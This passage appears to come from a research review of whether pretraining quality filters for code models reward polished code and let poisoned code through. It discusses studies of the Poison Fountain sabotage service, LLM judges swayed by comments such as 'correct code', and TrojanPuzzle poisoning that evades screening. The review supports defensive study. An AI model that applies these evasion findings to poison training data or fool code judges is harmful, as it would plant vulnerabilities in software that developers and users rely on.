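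Poisoned and clean files of the same kind therefore pass at similar rates, so a developer should not expect a filter to reduce or increase the danger of poisoning.

This view rejects the assumption, identified by Zhang and colleagues, "that a document's surface quality reflects its content". They note that nobody had tested it against fluent material that is deliberately wrong. Defective Poison Fountain code got through curation about as often as its clean counterpart, and so did files from three published attacks. They conclude that curation checks format, not correctness. Extending that conclusion to learned code filters is an extrapolation.

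Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, reach a similar conclusion from web text. They developed HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how often text that an attacker posts on other people's web pages ends up in training data. They found that poisoned comments got through filtering at about the same rate as genuine ones. Their explanation is that filters score whole documents and are "not specifically designed to detect adversarial injections".

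Whole-document scoring explains a lot in their setting, because the planted comments averaged under 40 words and the rest of the page mostly determined the score. An attacker who publishes a code file writes all of it, so there is no honest text around the poison to raise the score. But the explanation also applies to a long file with a single bad line. In the backup program from the first section, the weak cipher mode is one choice among about 1,000 tokens, and any effect it has on the score is combined with the effects of everything else in the file.

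### Where the views are compatible

Much of the conflict between the three views disappears once it is clear which files each one compares, and a single filter can support the central claim of all three. A filter that responds only to presentation would give almost the same score to the backup program that uses the insecure ECB mode and a repaired copy of it, as the indifference view predicts. It would score both above the scientist's untidy but harmless script, which is the polish view's objection to filters. It would score a file of random characters lowest, which is the main benefit claimed in the barrier view.

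The acceptance ratio is the keep rate for poisoned files divided by the keep rate for ordinary files. It should be above 1 under the polish view, below 1 under the barrier view, and close to 1 under the indifference view. But supporters of the polish view have in mind ordinary public code, including untidy files, while Zhang and colleagues compare poisoned files mainly with sound files of the same kind. The same poisoned files could have a ratio of 1.5 against all public Python and 1.0 against well-documented Python.

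The answer also depends on the filter. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French language models, describes an experiment that hid benchmark questions in a large web corpus and compared how different quality classifiers ranked them. The classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM pushed the questions up the ranking, but the team's own classifier did not do so significantly. The text was the same each time, so the difference came from the classifiers' training. Code filters probably vary in the same way. A rubric that gives a zero for severe security issues, as the one in *CodeAlchemy* does, gives a filter some chance of blocking poisoned files, while a rubric about good teaching material leaves more room for polish to raise their scores.

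The effect also depends on how strict the filter is. A filter that drops only the worst tenth of files, as Seed-Coder's does, treats a tidy poisoned file much like any other decent file. A filter that keeps only the top few percent must reject some fluent files, so small differences in presentation can decide which ones stay.

The remaining conflict is over whether a scorer can mark down an otherwise fluent file because it contains an error. The barrier view holds that it can, and the indifference view denies this. They cannot both be right about the same filter and error.

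### Four points of disagreement

**Do scorers prefer the style of model-written code?** The style gap is the difference in score between two files that do the same thing but differ in presentation. The polish view depends on this gap being large. The indifference view is also compatible with a large gap, as long as sound and poisoned files benefit equally. Language models may not always favor polish in code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that, in code completion, language-model judges gave less weight than developers did to explicitness and clarity, and more to whether the code did its job. In chat, the judges instead overvalued explanation and clarity. Rating files for training is a different task from either, so an annotator's preferences need a separate test. That test should also distinguish a preference for tidy code from a preference for language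 models' particular habits, because the second would put even tidy human authors at a disadvantage.

**Can scorers detect bad content?** The correctness gap is the difference in score between a sound file and a similar-looking file that contains an error. If the style gap and the correctness gap simply add up, a tidy file with an error outranks an untidy sound one whenever the style gap is larger. With a style gap of 1 point and a correctness gap of 0.4, the tidy file with the error scores 0.6 points higher. A filter can therefore detect errors and still favor the attacker over untidy authors. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which large proprietary models were the most reliable judges of code, while smaller or open models often accepted incorrect code. Newer models are much better at finding bugs, which should improve the annotator's ratings, but the small scorer may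 not pick up the improvement.

How much a higher quality score helps an attack depends on whether the attack needs a certain share of the training data or a certain number of files. Suppose that a small fraction p of the crawled files is poisoned, and that poisoned files pass the filter r times as often as ordinary ones (the acceptance ratio). After filtering, the poisoned share is roughly p × r, so an attack that needs a given share gains in proportion to r. The ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the fraction of ordinary files the filter keeps, so it is at most about 2.3 for a filter that keeps 43% of them and about 1.1 for one that keeps 90%.

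Souly and colleagues found that a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, almost regardless of the amount of clean data. If so, what matters is how many poisoned files survive the filter, whether or not they survive more often than honest files. An attacker can make up for a low keep rate by publishing more files, unless near-deduplication or someone's suspicion prevents it. A higher quality score then saves the attacker effort, but it decides the outcome only when the attacker cannot publish many files.

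All three views allow for checks beyond a quality score, but they differ on how much those checks must do. In the barrier view, the checks supplement a filter that already removes a good deal of poisoned code. In the indifference view, they must provide the entire defense. Zhang and colleagues recommend verifying the interfaces that code imports, the way programs behave, and the factual claims in text. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, calls the safety of the pretraining corpus the "first-line" defense for code models. It describes filters that search for known exploits and unsafe functions, and advises developers to have people spot-check a small share of files as the data changes. It also notes that no widely adopted standard exists for code corpora, so developers either trust a data provider's opaque curation or build their own checks, often inconsistently.

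Checks of this kind may miss the same poisoned code as the filters. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* points out that researchers have evaluated existing detection methods mainly on attacks with a trigger. Some of these methods look for a group of poisoned examples that differ from the rest in a model's internal representations. An attacker who replaces safe code with vulnerable code that does the same job may leave no such group to find. If the checks fail on this kind of poison, the case for relying on them instead of a quality score is much weaker, and even a scorer that detects only some errors is worth having.

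## Do scorers prefer code written or polished by language models?

Trained code filters probably give higher scores to code written or polished by language models, although no published study appears to have measured this. Classifiers score web pages higher after a language model has reworked their presentation, and comments, names and length affect the scores that language models give to code. There is much less evidence that scorers reward the habits of one particular model more than the tidiness a careful human author could also supply.

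### Where a preference could come from

A scorer could pick up a preference for model-written code from its training examples, from the annotator model or from the rubric.

Training examples matter most for filters that compare files with a set of good examples, as DCLM's web classifier does with text partly written by GPT-4. None of the code filters described so far has a good set that its developers call model-written, but model-written files can get in unnoticed. ByteDance built a filter of this type for the last part of Seed-Coder's pretraining. According to *Seed-Coder*, the developers trained a fastText classifier on about 100,000 good samples, picked by quality score, share of comments, imported packages and similar features. They did this in two or three rounds, adding newly found samples to the good set each time. If assistant-written files in a crawl score well, every round can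 add more of them.

ByteDance's choice of bad examples had a more direct effect. To keep the classifier from giving nearly everything a high score, the developers included bad examples that closely resembled the good ones, including files with high quality scores but no comments or docstrings (descriptions at the top of a Python function). A classifier trained this way learns to give well-made code lower scores for lacking comments. The classifier selected about 130 billion tokens.

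There is only weak evidence that an annotator also prefers code in its own style. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own functions with their ratings of other models' functions. Of the five most reliable judges, only GPT-4 overrated its own code more than other models' code, and only slightly. GPT-3.5 overrated its own functions by 0.13 points on average and CodeLlama 7B's by 0.14.

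A comparison in *CodeAlchemy*, a paper from IBM and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, points to the same conclusion. Three judge models chose between the paper's own synthetic code and synthetic code that Qwen3-32B had written for Nvidia's Nemotron collection. A judge from the Qwen family still preferred Python files rewritten by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in 87–96% of comparisons. Google's Gemma 3 27B chose files rewritten by a smaller Gemma model in fewer than half of its comparisons with each part of the Nemotron collection.

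This comparison is seriously limited because it has no human code. The researchers also paired samples at random, so the two files in a pair did different things. The gpt-oss files were nearly four times as long on average as Nemotron's rewritten ones (3,052 tokens against 798), so the judges may have been choosing the longer file. Even so, a strong preference for their own model family's style should still have shown up.

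Models from different companies may instead prefer the same kinds of code. Before choosing DeepSeek-V2-Chat as its annotator, ByteDance compared its ratings with those of GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-33B. The three models differed somewhat on which files should score zero, but their scores were otherwise consistent, both for individual files and overall. A different annotator would therefore probably not have changed much about what Seed-Coder's filter rewards. The rubric, which was the same for all three models, is more likely to have shaped this.

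### One function, two presentations

Here is a small Python function in a plain style:

```python
def f(a, n):
    r = []
    for i in range(0, len(a), n):
        r.append(a[i:i + n])
    return r
```

The next version does exactly the same thing:

```python
def split_into_batches(items, batch_size):
    """Split a list into consecutive batches.

    Args:
        items: The list to split.
        batch_size: The number of items in each batch.

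    Returns:
        A list of batches. The last one may be shorter.
    """
    batches = []
    for start in range(0, len(items), batch_size):
        # Take the next group of items.
        batches.append(items[start:start + batch_size])
    return batches
```

ByteDance's instructions to its annotator list 15 points to consider, apart from the conditions for a score of zero. The documented version does better on at least four: a reasonable amount of comments, docstrings, good names, and clear communication of what the code is for. The two versions are equal on nearly all the others, including the single point about syntax and logical errors. The plain version does better on none, unless the annotator thinks seven lines of description are too many for five lines of code.

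Many programmers would consider the second version better. It is easier to reuse, and training on it exposes a model to an English description paired with the code that carries it out. But a language model can turn the first version into the second in seconds, and the change is no evidence that the loop is correct.

The effect of documentation on a file's score depends on the annotator and on whether the small scorer can reproduce the difference. On 1,178 test files, Seed-Coder's scorer differed from the annotator's rating by an average of 0.91 points on a scale from 0 to 10. An error that large can hide a half-point difference due to style in any one file, but over thousands of files random errors largely cancel out and the style difference remains.

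### Rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia

The clearest measurement of how style affects trained classifiers' scores comes from a study by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, presented at the language-technology conference ACL in July 2026. They took a random sample of 100,000 documents from FineWeb, the web corpus behind FineWeb-Edu, and had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. They told the model to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

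| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Share of low-scoring pages that pass after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column gives the percentage of pages that scored 2 or lower as published and passed a threshold of 3 after Qwen rewrote them. The abstract puts the FineWeb-Edu figure at about 7%. Another 6% is a lot, because the FineWeb-Edu filter ordinarily keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. With a threshold of 4, the FineWeb-Edu filter still let through about 1% of the rewritten pages, making it the least effective of the three even though its mean score had changed least.

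The researchers sampled 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas, and the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every area.

In one of their examples, the score of a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76 after Qwen added a heading and put it in the third person. In another, a post inviting readers to answer a haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79. Neither page became more educational. But a page offering a classroom exercise on binary code went from 4.17 to 4.15, perhaps because it already looked like teaching material.

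The rubric explains part of this preference. FineWeb-Edu's instructions tell the annotator to count disorganized information against a page, to give a fourth point for a clear and consistent writing style, and to give a fifth for writing that is easy to follow. A classifier that raises a page's score for clearer writing is therefore partly doing what its developers asked for. The tea review shows how much clear writing can raise a score even when the content has almost nothing to do with education.

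The researchers also checked the annotator against people by having three master's students use the same rubric to rate 100 documents, drawn from those whose scores had changed most. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers' conclusion that much of the trouble begins with the annotator seems plausible, but the figure does not show whether the annotator prefers polished writing. An annotator that rated every page 0.77 points too high, plain or polished, would produce the same gap without any style preference, and a higher threshold would correct for it. To measure a style preference, the researchers would have needed the students to rate both versions of each page so that they could compare the gaps. The average gap is also unlikely to be 0.77 points for the web in general, because the researchers sampled from the documents whose scores had changed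 most.

The study also cannot separate the effect of Wikipedia's style from that of Qwen's. A language model wrote every polished version, so the classifiers may have responded to the encyclopedic format, to the smooth phrasing typical of language models, or to both. Pages rewritten by human editors would have made a useful comparison.

Most importantly, the study concerns prose. Code classifiers build on different models, and an editor has less freedom with code because rewording a line can break it. Comments, names and layout are still easy to change, and these are the features that code rubrics mention.

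### What sways a judge of code

For code, researchers have mostly tested language models that act as judges. Moon and colleagues took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one wrong human solution to each. They removed all comments and then added one surface cue at a time:

- a comment suggesting that an expert wrote the code
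- a comment that reads "correct code"
- a comment suggesting that a beginner wrote it
- comments that describe a different task from the one the code performs
- random strings of 24 letters in place of the variable names
- an unused function at the top of the file

The table shows how much each cue changed the accuracy of two of the judges on the Python solutions, in percentage points. A judge that becomes more lenient approves more correct code and more wrong code, so its accuracy rises on correct code and falls on wrong code.

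| Cue | GPT-4o, correct code | GPT-4o, wrong code | Llama 3.1 70B, correct code | Llama 3.1 70B, wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue (accuracy) | 84.7% | 63.1% | 49.0% | 83.5% |
| "Correct code" | +7.5 | −12.1 | +34.3 | −25.4 |
| Expert author | −0.1 | −2.3 | −2.8 | 0.0 |
| Beginner author | −5.1 | +7.9 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Wrong task description | −24.2 | +19.4 | −24.5 | +9.5 |
| Random names | +2.6 | −7.7 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
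| Unused function | −7.0 | +4.1 | −4.6 | −0.7 |

GPT-4o's largest change in accuracy was a fall of 26.7 points on correct Java code, from 86.5% to 59.8%, after the researchers added comments describing the wrong task. This is a penalty for misleading comments and doesn't support the idea that scorers reward polish. The mistake is also fairly reasonable, since a comment that contradicts the code often means something is wrong. The result for Llama 3.1 70B, a close successor of the Llama 3 70B model that annotated Stack-Edu, is more worrying. Two words changed its accuracy on correct Python by 34.3 points and made it approve many more wrong programs.

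A comment's content evidently affects these judges more than its presence. The random names are the only cue that directly concerns tidiness. In a follow-up test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, single-letter names made the judge stricter, while random names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and longer names strengthened this effect.

Length may be the cue most relevant to polished files. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but when the researchers added eight to the Python solutions, making the files five or six times as long, Gemini's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 89.3% on correct code and fell from 63.5% to 46.7% on wrong code. Descriptions, error handling and tests also make a file longer, and a judge that treats length as a sign of thoroughness would reward them whatever their content.

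In *Bias in the Loop*, researchers at the University of British Columbia changed the judges' instructions but not the code. They asked three judges to choose the better candidate in each of 5,352 pairs, which covered new programs, repairs and tests. They added one of eleven notes about the first candidate, such as a claim that it came from a well-known model or that most developers had preferred its style. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the note sometimes favored the right answer and sometimes the wrong one.

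A note calling the first candidate a refined revision, "edited for clarity and correctness", had a large effect on Qwen3-4B's judgments. On new programs, its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 76.7% when the note was on the right answer and fell from 75.4% to 65.5% when it was on the wrong one. A note saying a candidate came from the judge's own model family hardly mattered there (67.5% against 67.4% when it favored the right answer), which again suggests that self-preference is weak.

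Other notes made judges less likely to choose the candidate described. When a note described the right answer as long and highly detailed, Qwen3-4B's accuracy dropped to 57.6%. A note about rich formatting and engaging trivia cut a GPT judge's accuracy on choosing between tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. So judges can penalize a candidate for seeming polished, at least when a note describes it in those words. One of the Qwen judges gave a verdict in the required format on only about 44% of inputs, so small differences between notes may be unreliable.

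These two studies test judges rather than trained filters, which limits how far their results apply here. A filter scores only the file, so it never sees a note in the instructions, and its annotator rated general quality instead of correctness. A comment inside the file does reach both the annotator and the small scorer. But few real programs contain the comment "correct code", so a scorer trained on an ordinary sample of files would have little chance to learn the annotator's preference for it. Comments, docstrings and long descriptive names are common, so a small scorer can easily learn any preference the annotator has for them.

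### Documentation sites and forums

The language model that rated web pages for Seed-Coder also gave high scores to documentation sites, online shops and pages about colors. It gave forums low scores even when they contained valuable material. ByteDance's developers attribute the difference to format.

The online shops make this more convincing, because their product pages are unlikely to teach a model more about programming than a discussion among programmers would. Layout is a better explanation for their scores. A preference for documentation over forums could reflect real quality, since documentation usually has fewer wrong answers. ByteDance gives no figures for the differences.

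The developers corrected for this by setting a separate threshold and sampling rate for each category of site, which gave them about 1.2 trillion tokens of web data. This approach works only for differences that somebody has noticed and can assign to a category. It also leaves the scorer unchanged, so within a category a neatly formatted page still outranks an untidy one with the same content. For example, a forum thread in which one participant pasted a tidy, assistant-written answer may well outrank other forum threads.

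Separate thresholds for each programming language similarly keep a filter from favoring one language over another because of its conventions, but the filter can still favor a documented Python file over an undocumented one.

### Files that a model has rewritten

Some developers use language models to rewrite training code, then score the rewritten code. This comes closest to a direct test of whether scorers rate model-written code higher.

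JD.com, for instance, had a model rewrite functions, files and small groups of files in a form closer to documentation and instructions, while keeping what the code was meant to do. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* reports typical scores above 8 for this code, but JD.com kept only the rewritten samples that scored above 7, and the originals had already passed the filters. The result shows that rewritten code can score very well, but without the scores of the same code before rewriting, or the share of rewritten samples that fell below 7, it does not show that rewriting raises the score.

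*CodeAlchemy* does compare scores before and after rewriting. The researchers sampled 500 files for each combination of language and original quality score, had gpt-oss-20b rewrite them, and had gpt-oss-120b score both versions. The rewritten files scored about 8 out of 10 regardless of their original scores. This is a large effect, since Stack-Edu files averaged below 5 in most languages even though Hugging Face had already filtered them.

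However, the gain is larger than a change in style alone would produce, because the model also added unit tests, documentation and stand-ins for missing dependencies. A rewritten file therefore often did more than the original. The judge also belonged to the same model family as the rewriter, and it was not a trained filter. The researchers did train a filter to score the rest of the corpus faster, by fine-tuning SmolLM2-360M, a small model, on 10,000 scored files per language.

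In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran model-written text through something closer to a real curation pipeline, but the text was YouTube comments, not code. They collected more than a million human comments from 2018 and 2019, before language models were common, and generated others with 35 models from nine providers. They joined the comments into documents of 256–512 tokens, removed duplicates and unreadable or improbable text, and scored the rest with published classifiers for educational value and document quality.

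Human comments and the most varied model-written set survived the filtering best. In that model-written set, many models each wrote about a different aspect of the video. Educational scores were similar for all sets and mostly low. On document quality, text from models that weren't assigned aspects fell mostly in the middle tier, while human text was more spread out.

This does not support a general preference for model-written text. A model's fluency did not raise the educational score of content with little to teach, such as most comments on a video. That differs from the tea review, perhaps because the models were imitating casual comments and were not asked to write like an encyclopedia. If so, the format a model adopts matters more than whether a model wrote the text. The retention figures also show that filters for repetitive text remove more from a source whose documents resemble one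 another.

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, has used a code filter such as Stack-Edu's to score human-written and model-written programs that do the same task and behave the same way. The closest evidence is Hugging Face's warning that its C++ classifier may overfit to thoroughly commented code.

### Does model-written code deserve higher scores?

A scorer that ranks model-written code higher is correct if that code is better. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether it is better, largely because they compare the models with different groups of people.

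Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025), in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, counted code smells in Java programs from four models and in reference solutions to the same tasks. Code smells are patterns, such as overlong methods, that suggest a program will be hard to maintain. The models' programs had 63% more smells on average, from 42% more for Falcon to 85% more for Codex. The gap was larger for more complex tasks and more advanced topics.

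Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for Python. They compared GPT-4o's solutions with human ones using SonarQube, a tool that looks for faults in code without running it. GPT-4o's solutions had fewer bugs and would take less effort to fix, although on the hardest problems they sometimes had structural faults that the human solutions lacked. The paper also cites a comparison in which ChatGPT's Java snippets were cleaner and more consistently named than Stack Overflow answers.

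The choice of human code explains much of the disagreement. Paul and colleagues used solutions by textbook authors and highly rated answers from Stack Overflow, which people had written or selected for others to learn from. The human solutions in the Python study came from programming-contest sites, where people write to pass tests, often in a hurry. A quality filter instead compares model-written code with the ordinary contents of public repositories. Model-written code probably looks better than most of that, given the low average scores that *CodeAlchemy* reports for Stack-Edu, even if it falls short of textbook code. Falcon and Codex are also several generations behind current systems, so the number of smells has probably fallen since.

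The test results in the Python study matter more for poisoning than its main result. When the researchers ran the solutions against tests, the human ones did best. GPT-4o passed 86% on the first attempt when its prompt included sample solutions to the same problem, and 47% after the researchers had fine-tuned it. Yet a tool that only inspects code found more faults in the human solutions. A learned filter also only inspects code, so it may prefer model-written code for qualities that are real but have little to do with whether the code works.

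Training results offer another way to check whether high scores are deserved, and the evidence is mixed. *CodeAlchemy* trained one model on raw Python files that had scored above 4 and another on files that had scored lower. The first did better on HumanEval (29.9 against 26.2), so the scores carried some useful information. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* had Llama 3.3 70B rate Python code on ten criteria drawn from Google's style guide, including readability, modularity and naming. Dropping everything below 6 improved HumanEval results by less than one point over filtering with a linter, a tool that automatically checks code for style violations and likely mistakes. For this benchmark, then, the model's ratings added little to the linter's checks. The researchers dropped the scoring step and used their computing time to rewrite code instead.

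Rewriting helped, but the best-scoring code was not the best training data. *CodeAlchemy* reports that a model trained only on rewritten code scored 40.9 on HumanEval, against 28.7 for one trained on raw code. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the model trained on rewritten code scored 5.6, against 58.7 for the other. Many MBPP tests call functions by unconventional names such as is_Power_Of_Two, and the model had learned from the rewritten code to put every name in the standard form, so those calls failed. The researchers call this a naming mismatch, not a loss of ability, but it shows that uniformly polished training data can change a model's habits.

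They then had a much weaker model, Gemma 3 4B, rewrite the Python files, and judges liked the result less. In comparisons with Nemotron's rewritten code, gpt-oss-120b chose the Gemma version 44% of the time and the stronger model's version 94% of the time. But a model trained on the Gemma version did better on both benchmarks than one trained on the stronger model's version, scoring 38.4 against 34.1 on HumanEval and 63.0 against 5.6 on MBPP. The weaker model had kept more of the original variety. Most of the MBPP difference comes from names, and the judges also rated the Gemma version as less correct, so they were not simply wrong, though their preference did not predict which files would be more useful for training.

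### How much code on GitHub is model-written

A polished file stands out less as the ordinary crawl contains more model-written code. The DeepLearning.AI article mentioned in the first section describes substantial amounts of such code in a 2025 crawl, and the amount has surely grown since. The exact share is hard to establish because programmers rarely record which lines an assistant wrote, and many files mix a person's code with a model's edits in the same function.

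Researchers therefore rely on detectors. *SIEVE* (2026), a tool for building research collections from GitHub, scores every record by how likely it is that a language model wrote it. The detector's training data was 114,186 snippets in Python, Java, JavaScript and C++, about half written by humans and half by nine models. On held-out snippets, it found 97.1% of the model-written ones, and 92.6% of those it flagged were model-written.

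These figures come from a test set in which about half the snippets were model-written, so they can overstate how well the detector would work in a survey of GitHub. They imply that it also flags about 8.5% of human snippets. In a collection where models wrote 5% of the code, it would flag 0.05 × 97.1% + 0.95 × 8.5%, or about 13%, and most of the flagged code would be human. If models wrote 50% of the code, it would flag about 53%, which is close to the true share.

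Two further problems could make an estimate too high or too low. The test snippets came from the same nine models as the training snippets, and the developers say their results do not establish how well the detector handles code from other models, so it may miss code from newer ones. The human examples came from repositories created after January 2024, when many programmers already used assistants, so some of them may be model-written.

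The false alarms would also matter to a developer who tried to offset a quality filter's preference by lowering the scores of files that look model-written. With a detector like this one, the developer would lower the scores of about one human snippet in twelve, probably including many by people who write the way assistants do, with regular formatting and a description for every function.

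## Can filters tell defective or poisoned code from sound code?

Filters tend to remove poison that looks like noise and keep poison that looks like ordinary code. In the most detailed study, Zhang and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security ran data from a working poisoning service through reproductions of four public curation pipelines. However, their code pipeline uses only rules, and they tested learned classifiers on text. Whether a learned code filter would do better depends largely on how well language models can find faults in code, which researchers have measured separately.

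### What Poison Fountain serves

Website owners who want to sabotage AI training redirect crawlers to Poison Fountain, which answers each request with newly generated text or code that contains deliberate faults. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on its launch in January 2026 and quoted its makers' aim to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The developer released 11 versions of the generator between February and June, so any measurement describes the service only at the time it was taken.

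The CISPA team collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, of which 98.0% were unique. They sorted 1,003 responses as code and 968 as text, and set aside 29 that mixed the two or did not parse. They then drew a random sample of 164 code documents and 158 text documents, and three members of the team checked each one by hand. A document counted as defective if most of the three found at least one of four faults:

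- a programming interface that does not exist, such as a type in a Rust file whose name contains the word "Error" once too often
- misuse of a real interface, as in a Swift program that writes an empty value when there is data and tries to write the data when there is none
- a false factual claim, such as a reference to Python 3.20, a version that does not exist
- broken logic, which in a text document can be a scrambled sentence

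The auditors found faults in 109 of the code documents (66.5%) and 110 of the text documents (69.6%). Broken logic was the most common fault overall, appearing in 56.7% of the code documents and 62.7% of the text documents. The auditors also found that 57.9% of the code documents misused a real interface and 41.8% of the text documents stated an invented fact.

The three auditors agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92 on whether a document was defective. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

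κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the rate at which raters agree and p_e is the rate at which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. At 0.92, the faults must be fairly plain to a person who reads the whole document and looks for them.

The team did not audit ordinary GitHub files in the same way. Programmers also misuse interfaces and write broken logic, so the auditors would have found some of these faults there too. The rate in ordinary code is probably much lower than 66.5%, but the study doesn't show how much lower. The auditors also found no fault in a third of the sampled code. The service seems to build its output from real material, since the passages that recurred between responses were genuine identifiers, license texts and the like. That would explain why the rest looks so normal.

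### Faulty code under a rule-based pipeline

To see whether curation removes such code, the researchers reproduced StarCoder2's deduplication and rules. They applied this pipeline to the 1,003 code documents from Poison Fountain, 2,000 files from The Stack, and 2,000 raw files from 104 GitHub repositories. The repositories covered eight languages and had between 5 and 500 stars, so the sample wasn't limited to famous projects.

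The pipeline kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, 95.0% of the raw GitHub files and 95.3% of The Stack. The acceptance rate for Poison Fountain code was therefore 0.99 times the rate for raw GitHub code, and a gap of 1.4 points could easily be chance in samples of this size. Curation also left the defect rate of the audited Poison Fountain code nearly unchanged, at 66.5% before curation and 65.2% among the documents that passed.

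This is hardly surprising, because none of the rules concerns what the code does. The more interesting result is that stricter automatic checks would not have helped much. The researchers tried several that StarCoder2 does not use:

| Check | Poison Fountain code | The Stack |
|---|---|---|
| Imports that do not resolve | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Python files that refer to a nonexistent name in the standard library | 3.4% | 3.8% |
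| Median length | 130 lines | 66 lines |
| Median number of functions | 4 | 2 |

Poison Fountain's code was syntactically valid 99.7% of the time, about the same rate as real code. Discarding files with unresolved imports would remove a larger share of The Stack than of the poison. Near-deduplication would find few matches, because the service writes a new document for each request and every fault the auditors confirmed appeared only once among the 2,000 responses.

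The Poison Fountain service sends its code to web crawlers, so the test assumes that somebody uploads that code to public repositories. The researchers note that a tool for doing this already exists. They also found ten Poison Fountain code documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and all ten passed the StarCoder2 steps. With only ten documents, the true pass rate could be anywhere above about 72%.

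The main limit is that the 93.6% figure is for rules, not a learned code filter. A learned filter would remove more Poison Fountain files than StarCoder2's rules did, because it removes more files overall (Stack-Edu's Python classifier drops more than half of its input). The evidence is mixed on whether it would remove more faulty files than sound ones. The Poison Fountain files are longer than typical ones and contain more functions, which could help them pass because code rubrics reward complete, modular programs. But some rubrics also ask annotators to mark down logical errors.

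### Learned classifiers on faulty text

The CISPA team tested learned classifiers on Poison Fountain's faulty text, most of which looks like technical documentation. A FineWeb-Edu classifier scored it 1.21, compared with 1.14 for pages from FineWeb. This 0.07-point difference is much smaller than the 0.30 points that the same kind of classifier added when a model rewrote web pages in Wikipedia's style.

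Both scores are also far below any threshold that developers use. Hugging Face kept pages that scored 3 or higher, and Grigorev set the cut-off for web text at 2.75 and later at 3.2. Such a filter would discard most documents in either group. An attacker cares about the share that scores above the cut-off, which can't be worked out from the two overall scores. The result is good evidence that the classifier does not penalize invented facts, but poor evidence that it lets more faulty pages through.

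Run by itself, DCLM's classifier put 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold, against 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl. That acceptance ratio of 3.8 is the study's largest figure in support of the view that filters reward polish. But the raw pages include shop listings, menus and fragments, while nearly all of Poison Fountain's text is neat documentation or news. A fairer comparison would be with genuine documentation that contains no planted faults, and the researchers do not report how the classifier alone scored that.

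They ran genuine documentation through the complete pipelines. The table shows how much of each set survived FineWeb's pipeline, DCLM's, and that of C4, an older web corpus from Google.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw web crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

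DCLM's full pipeline kept only 0.1% of the Poison Fountain text, or about one document of the 968, but this doesn't show that it can detect poison. One rule, which the pipeline applies before its classifier, requires most words to contain a letter, and it accounts for 97.2% of all removals of Poison Fountain text. Documentation is full of numbers and symbols, so the rule discards genuine documentation as well. DCLM kept no larger a share of the real manuals than of the fake ones. FineWeb kept a smaller share of the real ones, 0.3% of the genuine documentation compared with 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text in that format.

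The 0.1% figure offers little reassurance to developers of code models. They want web pages such as manuals and tutorials, so they have good reason to relax the rule that removes them. Without that rule, filtering depends mostly on the classifier, which passed 42.6% on its own.

Comparing Poison Fountain's text with the whole raw crawl makes the poison look better than it should, because only 28.1% of the raw pages are in English and the pipelines remove the others for their language. Among raw pages that pass the language check, 33.2% survive FineWeb's pipeline and 46.8% survive C4's. Poison Fountain's text survives less often than these pages under FineWeb and about as often under C4. Its faults don't seem to affect the outcome under either pipeline. FineWeb's pipeline kept 27 of the 158 audited text documents, and 23 of those 27 were defective. That is a higher rate than in the whole sample,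 but the numbers are too small to show that the pipeline keeps faulty documents more often.

Graf and colleagues' test of planted web comments also included a learned quality classifier, built for Olmo 3's web text, with a separate threshold for each topic. Of the pages with planted comments that reached the classifier, 47.1% passed. Across all filtering steps, 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The researchers do not consider this difference significant. If it is real, the acceptance ratio of 0.76 modestly supports the barrier view, but the study doesn't show which step caused the difference.

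### Poison that hides from a search for bad code

Poison Fountain's faults are scattered and never repeat. An attacker who wants a particular vulnerability in other people's software needs a more consistent pattern, which a defender can search for. The attack by Schuster and colleagues, for example, put the insecure setting directly into the planted files. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) showed that content-based screening easily catches this kind of attack. In their example, an existing rule from Semgrep, a tool that searches code for risky patterns, identified every poisoned file.

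Files planted in the TrojanPuzzle attack never contain the complete insecure code, so they pass both tools that analyze each file for vulnerabilities and searches for known bad code. A model trained on these files can still suggest the complete code. The TrojanPuzzle paper concludes that developers should not rely on this type of screening, and that harmless-looking material anywhere in a file can affect a model.

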